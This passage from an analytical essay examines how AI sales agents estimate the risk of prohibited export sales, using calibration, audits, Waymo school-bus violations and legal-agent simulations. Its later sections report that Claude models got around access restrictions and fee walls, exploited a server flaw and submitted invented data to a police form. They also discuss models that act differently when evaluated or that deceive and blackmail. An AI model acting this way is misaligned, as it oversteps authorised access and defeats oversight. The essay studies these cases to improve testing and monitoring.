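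The company that uses an agent may also be the wrong one to choose its policy. If a supplier sells the same agent to fifty exporters with 200 orders each, and each exporter has one violation on average, that violation will look like bad luck to the exporter. Only the supplier can notice that there are about fifty violations in total. For an ordinary business, it seems most workable to combine a price on each order, a policy that someone reviews against yearly totals, and a cap that raises an alarm without stopping sales.

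### When every copy makes the same mistake

So far we have treated the risks as independent, but an agent's errors about different buyers can have a common cause even when the buyers' owners are unconnected. Copies of a model share trained parameters, and a company usually gives them the same instructions and databases. If the model misreads a certain kind of trust deed, all its copies will probably misread it. A hundred human clerks would be less likely to make the same mistake. Asking ten copies about a buyer may therefore provide little more evidence than asking one.

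The next table compares three situations in which each of 10,000 orders has a 0.5 percent chance of being a violation.

| | Exactly 50 are violations, but nobody knows which | Independent risks | Either all are violations or none are |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expected violations | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Usual result | 50 | 36 to 64 | 0 |
| Chance of no violations | 0 | Almost 0 | 99.5% |
| Standard deviation | 0 | 7 | 705 |
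| Average in the worst 1% of cases | 50 | About 70 | 5,000 |

Tarsney argues that it would be implausible to allow a large set of independent risks but forbid the same set when the number of victims is certain. That seems right for the pumps, because about fifty violations and exactly fifty are nearly the same result. The all-or-nothing case is very different, because the manufacturer has a 99.5 percent chance of earning $40 million and otherwise loses $1.96 billion. The average is still $30 million, so an agent that calculates the average profit on each order separately can't tell this gamble from the safe business in the other two columns.

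A chance constraint, which caps the probability of any violation, does worse because it favours the all-or-nothing case. That case has only a 0.5 percent chance of any violation, so it easily passes a 10 percent cap, while the independent orders fail it. The cap does not depend on how much goes wrong. A manufacturer worried about disasters should instead limit the average loss in the worst 1 percent of cases, which financial firms call expected shortfall.

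Most real errors will fall between these extremes, but a correlation of just 0.01 between any two orders raises the standard deviation from 7 violations to about 71. Splitting the orders between two models with unrelated faults would reduce the spread. In the all-or-nothing case, it would halve the size of each mass failure and roughly double the chance of one, so the expected number of violations would stay at fifty.

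### What to sample and when

Shared errors are more dangerous than independent ones, but they are also easier to find. If either all 10,000 sales are unlawful or none are, thoroughly investigating one buyer shows which is true. If the risks are independent, investigating 200 buyers finds on average one of the 50 violations and misses the other 49. Such an audit estimates the error rate but does little to reduce it. Even 300 clean results would show only that the rate is probably below 1 percent.

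In an intermediate case, there is a 90 percent chance that the model reads ownership documents properly, in which case 0.1 percent of the buyers it clears are blocked. There is a 10 percent chance that it has a systematic fault, which raises that share to 4.1 percent. The average is still 0.5 percent, but the manufacturer will have either about ten violations or about 410.

Before shipping anything, the manufacturer could pay to have 200 of the buyers investigated at $300 each, or $60,000 in total, and pause if three or more are blocked. If the model has the fault, the sample will contain about eight blocked buyers, and the manufacturer will pause about 99 percent of the time. If the model is sound, the manufacturer will pause about once in 900 times. When the fault exists, stopping avoids an expected loss of about $41 million on the other 9,800 orders, so the audit is worth roughly $4 million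 on average, less the cost of the delay.

The audit also provides a good reason to treat later orders differently from earlier ones, because once the sample has revealed the fault, the risk for each remaining buyer is 4.1 percent, above the 2 percent threshold. Under a cap, by contrast, the agent refused the twenty-second order with no new evidence about it.

A random sample can still miss a fault that affects only one kind of buyer. If 100 of the 10,000 buyers are owned through an unusual type of trust, a sample of 200 will include none of them about 13 percent of the time, and usually only a few. Sampling some buyers from each type of ownership, each country's registers and each database the agent uses is safer. The investigator must also work differently from the agent, since another copy of the same model would probably misread the same deeds. The manufacturer needs a fresh sample after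 each update to the model or a database, even if many earlier orders had no errors, because an update can introduce a new fault into every copy at once.

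## How well AI systems estimate facts and decide to check

Every rule so far requires an estimate of p, the probability that a sale is prohibited. An agent that puts p at 1 percent when the true rate is 5 percent can do the arithmetic correctly and still make the wrong decision. An agent also has to recognise when to look further, and change course if it finds something alarming. Incidents involving self-driving cars and AI models show how these last two steps can go wrong.

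### Calibration

An agent is calibrated if events happen as often as it estimates. For example, about 5 percent of the buyers it rates 5 percent likely to be prohibited should turn out to be prohibited. Suppose two sales agents each rate 1,000 buyers, and investigators later establish who owned each buyer.

| Agent's estimate | Number of buyers | Prohibited buyers, agent A | Prohibited buyers, agent B |
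| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 600 | 6 | 30 |
| 5% | 300 | 15 | 15 |
| 20% | 100 | 20 | 20 |

Agent A is calibrated. Agent B is calibrated when it estimates a 5 or 20 percent chance that a buyer is prohibited, but it is overconfident about the buyers it considers safest. It gave those 600 buyers a 1 percent chance, and 30 of them, or 5 percent, were prohibited. A single order could not reveal this overconfidence, because some buyers given a 1 percent chance by a calibrated agent are prohibited too.

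Besides calibration, an agent needs what forecasters call resolution, the ability to separate risky cases from safe ones. An agent that knew only that 41 of agent A's 1,000 buyers were prohibited could rate every buyer at 4.1 percent and be perfectly calibrated. With a threshold of 2 percent and no way to check, it would refuse them all. Agent A, which has resolution, would ship to the 600 buyers it rated at 1 percent and earn $1.2 million, even after six violations.

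The usual scores can hide agent B's fault. One common measure averages the gap between the estimates and the actual rates. Agent B is off by four percentage points for 600 buyers and exact for the rest, so its average gap is 2.4 points, which looks small. Another measure, the Brier score, averages the squared difference between each estimate and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Estimating 1 percent when the true rate is 5 percent worsens that score by 0.0016 on average, and so does estimating 54 percent when the true rate is 50 percent. But only the first error changes the decision of an agent that refuses above 2 percent. A manufacturer choosing a model for this job should give more weight to its calibration near the threshold than to its overall score.

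### A 1 percent estimate when the true rate is 5 percent

If agent B can only ship or refuse, its mistake makes it ship when it should refuse. It estimates the rate at 1 percent, where shipping would gain $2,000 per order. The true rate is 5 percent, so shipping loses $6,000 per order. Over the 600 orders, agent B expects to earn $1.2 million but loses $3.6 million.

The mistake does much less damage if the agent can run the $50 ownership search from the earlier examples. Checking is the best choice at both 1 percent and 5 percent, so agent B runs the search, as it would have with the right estimate.

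| | Agent B's estimate | True rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the search | 1% | 5% |
| After a clear result | 0.11% | 0.55% |
| After a flag | 15% | 49% |

Agent B's figures are wrong in every row, but it still makes the right decisions, shipping after a clear result and refusing after a flag. The manufacturer earns $2,580 per order instead of the $3,516 that agent B expected. A cheap and fairly accurate check therefore makes the agent less dependent on good calibration. This is a reason to check, but the value of information doesn't include it when calculated from the agent's own estimate.

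This protection has limits. An agent that put p at 0.1 percent for the same buyers would skip the search and lose $6,000 per order. Agent B can also go wrong if it runs a second, independent $50 search after a flag. If the second result is clear, Agent B lowers its estimate of p to 1.9 percent, just under the threshold, and ships. The true risk is about 9 percent, and each such sale loses about $14,000 on average. A poor starting estimate can therefore cause no error at the first check but still mislead the agent when it weighs a clear second result against the earlier flag.

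### Guessing and declining

A model that lacks a fact can guess or decline to answer. Two models might each answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly but handle the other 400 differently. If the first answers 240 wrongly and declines 160, 29 percent of its answers are wrong. If the second answers 20 wrongly and declines 380, about 3 percent of its answers are wrong. A compliance officer could rely far more on the second model's answers, even though both models give the same number of correct ones.

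A tendency to guess may be sensible in one setting and dangerous in another. On a quiz that gives a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, a model loses nothing by guessing. But the sales agent, if it can't check, should ship only when it is more than 98 percent sure that the sale is lawful. A developer who moves a model from the quiz to the sales job has to change how sure it must be before it acts, because the model may not adjust on its own. A low rate of guessing doesn't prove good judgement either, because a model can achieve one by declining questions that it would have got right.

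An ownership search also requires the agent to read several documents correctly. To establish who owns the pump buyer, an agent may have to read a share register, a trust deed, two filings on a holding company and the terms of a licence. If it reads each one correctly 97 percent of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it reads all five correctly only 86 percent of the time.

An agent can at least treat inconsistent readings as a warning. If it reads the trust deed five times and twice names a different beneficiary, its reading is unreliable and it should ask someone. Agreement is weaker evidence of reliability, because repeated readings by one model can share a mistake.

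A test that counts right answers and wrong guesses doesn't measure how well a model estimates the probability of a legal element such as ownership. Its score depends on whether the model gives settled answers, while the sales agent has to judge from an incomplete file whether the risk is 0.5 percent or 5 percent. "I don't know who owns this company" is an honest answer in both cases, but the agent should ship at 0.5 percent if it can't investigate further, and refuse at 5 percent. A model that rarely guesses wrong could still be very bad at distinguishing the two risks.

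### Waymo cars and stopped school buses

There are public records of AI systems breaking a traffic law that depends on a fact they could observe. Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. On 17 October 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, opened an investigation into Waymo cars that failed to stop properly for school buses. Media reports prompted the investigation (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). The next month an NHTSA official asked the company about a letter from the school district in Austin, Texas, which cited 19 documented incidents, and asked whether Waymo had stopped operating at pick-up and drop-off times, as the district had requested (Topka, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). By late January 2026 the Austin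 count had reached 23, and schools in Atlanta had recorded nine incidents since May 2025, according to Education Week (2026).

Waymo explained the main cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (NHTSA, 2025). The company designs its cars to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. Some cars then stopped or slowed for a school bus but drove on while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out, because the software wrongly determined that they might be blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. Waymo linked 12 citations to this behaviour, all between 25 September and 14 November 2025, and reported no collisions. It updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November and filed the recall in December.

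The cars had already begun to yield, so a better estimate of whether the bus was showing its signals would not have prevented these violations. The software wrongly predicted that the car was in the way and let that prediction outweigh the signals. The equivalent in the pump case would be an agent that finds a blocked majority owner but ships anyway because it expects the customer to complain about a delay. To remedy the problem, Waymo changed the order of priority so that a car no longer puts getting out of the way above staying still for a bus that is showing its signals.

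### A check that gave the wrong answer

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, describes a different failure after the update in its preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car met a school bus that had stopped in Austin to pick up students, with red lights flashing and two stop arms out. The car was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a question to a Waymo remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the arms were still out.

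The car checked before it acted, but the person it asked was wrong. Whether it should have trusted the answer depends on what it already had reason to believe. Suppose the car estimated a 90 percent chance that the signals were active, and that its assistants recognise 95 percent of active signals and wrongly report 2 percent of inactive ones as active. Out of 1,000 such stops, 900 buses have active signals, and the assistants wrongly answer "No" for 45 of them and correctly answer "No" for 98 of the other 100. After a "No", the chance that the signals are active is therefore 45 in 143, or 31 percent. A car that weighs the answer as evidence would stay stopped instead of taking the "No" as permission to drive on.

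Even a car that started at 50 percent would still face a risk of about 5 percent. If passing a loading bus is 999 times as bad as waiting needlessly, the threshold is 0.1 percent, and the assistants' "No" would justify driving on only if they missed fewer than about one active signal in a thousand. The figures are invented, but the comparison isn't sensitive to them, because waiting does so little harm. The car could also have made a better check by watching until the bus finished loading, pulled in its arms and drove away. A pump buyer's hidden owner, by contrast, may stay hidden for years.

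The legal significance of the car's honest mistake depends on what state of mind, if any, the offence requires. The NTSB cites section 545.066 of the Texas Transportation Code and describes the violation as a driver's failure to stop, or remain stopped, for a stopped school bus displaying its signals. That description includes no state of mind, but this doesn't quite settle the question. Under the Texas Penal Code, as under the *Model Penal Code*, an offence that names no state of mind still requires one unless its definition plainly dispenses with it. The assistant's "No" is no defence if Texas courts treat this traffic rule as strict liability, but a driver who stopped, asked and got a clear answer would have a good argument if they require recklessness. Waymo's engineers should probably plan for strict liability, because it is common for traffic rules and because a child crossing the road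 is in the same danger either way.

The violations continued after the software update. On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the remedy had worked, because most of the incidents had happened after Waymo said the remedy was fully in place, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026). Both accounts can be true, and incidents after the update don't prove that the original fault survived it, since the January car passed the bus because of a person's answer.

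These counts omit the stopped buses that Waymo cars handled correctly, so they are not violation rates. They also don't show whether the cars do better or worse than human drivers. Of the six vehicles that passed the Austin bus in January, five were ordinary passenger vehicles. The counts exist because Austin's buses carry cameras that record every vehicle that fails to stop. Nothing similar records who secretly owns a pump buyer, so an exporter's agent could make mistakes for much longer before anyone counted them.

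### Restrictions that Claude worked around

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes four categories of unintended action that Claude models took on real websites and servers. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. It got around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee. It also used link-shortening services to evade the limits of its web-fetching tool. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

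Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, reports that the server belonged to a university, the fee was for a state agency's database, and the form was a police department's tip page, to which Claude sent invented information. Anthropic says the real-world impact was minimal. It cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that new monitoring tools reliably catch such behaviour. It says the tools blocked every case it described.

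Most of these failures seem to have little to do with poor estimates. A demand for a fee or a token is strong evidence that access without one is unauthorised, much as a flag is evidence that a buyer is blocked. An agent that sees the demand and looks for another way in already has the information it needs. Better calibration wouldn't help it, because the failure comes after the estimate. The police form may be different, since a model in a test might reasonably have wondered whether the page was real, but asking or leaving the form alone would have had almost no downside.

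Rijo points out that Anthropic doesn't report how many incidents it found, how many transcripts it reviewed or how often the behaviour occurred. We therefore can't tell whether Claude works around one restriction in ten or one in a million. Anthropic also began its review with cybersecurity tests, in which people ask a model to attack something, before widening it to other runs with internet access. The cases show that a current model can work around restrictions, but we can't use them to estimate how often a sales agent would.

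Anthropic had reported more serious incidents earlier in the year, in which Claude models took offensive actions against real systems during security exercises. Whether an attack was acceptable in those exercises depended on whether the target was a simulation. To test this in its September assessment, Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation and gave it to Claude Mythos 5. The model acknowledged a greater possibility of real-world harm but still took offensive actions.

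This experiment comes close to testing whether a model applies a factual threshold. The researchers raised the probability of the fact that made the act wrong, and the model's assessment moved in the right direction, but its choice stayed the same. An agent with a threshold would have stopped at some point as the evidence mounted. However, the result comes from an altered transcript of a single incident, and Anthropic adds that the models sometimes tried to stop the task, never tried to hide what they had done, and would be unlikely to act this way in ordinary use. An exporter should still ask for a test that records both the agent's estimate and its action, because an agent may log a good estimate without acting on it.

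### Simulated agents and legal cues

Some researchers build the response to evidence into the agent. Constant, Albarracin and Friston (2025), in *Normative active inference*, simulated a self-driving car that hears a siren while in the left lane. The law normally forbids the car to cross a solid line into the right lane, but requires it to do so if an emergency vehicle is coming. The model is based on active inference, a theory that describes an agent as assigning probabilities to things it can't observe directly and choosing actions that it expects to lead to the observations it prefers.

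The simulated car starts with a 12.5 percent probability that there is an emergency. Its model puts the chance of hearing a siren at 87.5 percent in an emergency and 12.5 percent otherwise. From those figures, one siren raises the probability of an emergency to 50 percent, and a second independent one raises it to 87.5 percent. Silence lowers it to 2 percent. The car is also set to avoid honks from other drivers, who honk when it crosses a solid line, but it gives much more weight to reaching the right lane in an emergency.

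Constant and colleagues ran seven conditions of ten decisions each, varying the type of lane line and whether there was an emergency. When the line was solid and there was no emergency, the car stayed in its lane, though with low confidence, which the researchers regard as useful vigilance. In an emergency, it crossed the solid line despite the honking. It crossed a dashed line whether or not there was an emergency. When the line changed from solid to dashed with no emergency, the car waited for the dashes before crossing.

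The simulation shows that a machine can use uncertain evidence about one fact to choose which of two legal rules to follow. The result is modest because the researchers chose the parameters by hand to illustrate the idea, and the model handles only this task. They also kept the initial probability of 12.5 percent and the siren's reliability the same in all seven conditions, so the runs don't show at what probability the car would change its decision. The car stays behind a full line to avoid being honked at. If the other drivers were silent, it would presumably cross, which makes it closer to Holmes's bad man than to an agent that accepts the rule.

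*PAVE* (Yehia, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) puts a stricter limit on agents that run on language models. Its simulated pedestrians and drivers encounter fires, traffic officers and jaywalkers. Before breaking a rule, an agent scores the situation from 1 to 100 on several factors, including the risk of detection and the benefit and legitimacy of breaking the rule. Legitimacy depends on whether obeying would cause real harm, whether the violation is as small as possible and whether a lawful alternative exists. If the legitimacy score is below the agent's threshold, the agent has to comply, however large the benefit and however small the risk of detection.

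That last feature addresses the trouble with expected sanctions, since an agent can't justify a violation just because no officer is nearby. Across three scenarios and four language models, Yehia and colleagues report that their agents broke a rule only when something justified it, kept following the other rules, and complied again afterwards. When the researchers removed the legitimacy test, the failures of ordinary agents returned. But each agent's threshold depends on its assigned personality, with cautious agents getting higher ones. This makes a simulated crowd realistic, but a manufacturer would not want its sanctions policy to depend on its agent's personality. The threshold also applies to a different question from the one the sales agent faces. These agents know that crossing on red breaks the rule and have to decide whether they are justified. The sales agent is willing to obey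 the rule but doesn't know whether it covers the sale.

The planning agent with faulty sensors, which made amends for violations that had never occurred, faced real uncertainty about a prohibited fact. Its designers did not set out to vary that uncertainty and record when the agent acted, checked or refused.

Researchers could build such a test fairly easily. They could write files on three groups of invented buyers, of whom, say, 0.1, 5 and 20 percent were prohibited, and offer the agent the $50 search. On the earlier figures, it should ship to the first group, check the second and refuse the third. The researchers could then tell the agent that the offence requires knowledge and see whether its behaviour changed. If they also asked for its estimate of p each time, they could distinguish poor estimates, such as 1 percent for buyers in the 5 percent group, from poor decisions, such as shipping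 after estimating 20 percent, which need a different fix.

### Agents that only appear to comply

*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* calls for evaluations of whether AI systems comply with the law in real-world settings. It also lists two levels of assurance a developer might aim for, a formal guarantee or a probabilistic specification. For the pumps, a formal guarantee could cover the agent's own steps, such as never shipping before a search has finished. It couldn't cover the prohibited fact, which is who owns the buyer. Only a probabilistic standard is possible there, and that needs test results people can trust.

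Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, doubts on technical grounds that AI agents can be made to follow the law reliably. She accepts that O'Keefe and colleagues' proposal is legally workable, and points to existing bodies, such as Spanish investment funds, that bear legal duties without being legal persons. But experiments have shown models recognising an evaluation and adjusting their behaviour to pass it, and Anthropic's researchers have observed capable agents deceiving and blackmailing people without being told to. An agent might therefore obey the law during testing and break it once supervision weakens, which she calls "performative compliance". She also criticises O'Keefe and colleagues for giving no technical reason to think that developers can instil obedience to law more easily than good values.

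The experiments show that such behaviour is possible, but not that it is common in commercial agents. Still, it is a concern for every rule that relies on the agent's own estimate. An agent that has learned that completed sales earn approval can log an estimate of 1 percent when its evidence supports 5 percent, and the threshold rule then allows the sale. The agent's written reasoning may not reveal this, because a deceptive model can omit its real grounds for acting there too, as Hernandez Delgado notes.

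She proposes a legal compliance benchmark that tests whether an agent's conduct changes with the context, training that makes lawfulness part of how a model understands itself, and monitoring after release. Monitoring looks the most useful of the three for factual estimates. After the pumps have shipped, the manufacturer can choose at random which buyers to investigate, so the agent cannot tell in advance which orders will be checked. If the agent gave each of 200 investigated orders a 1 percent chance of being prohibited, about two should turn out to be prohibited. If about ten do, its estimates are too low, either because it is dishonest or because it is overconfident.

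The manufacturer can stop relying on the estimates without knowing whether the agent was overconfident or deceptive, but it has to know before it retrains the agent. Showing an overconfident agent its mistakes may well improve its estimates, but a deceptive one might learn only which kinds of order people investigate.
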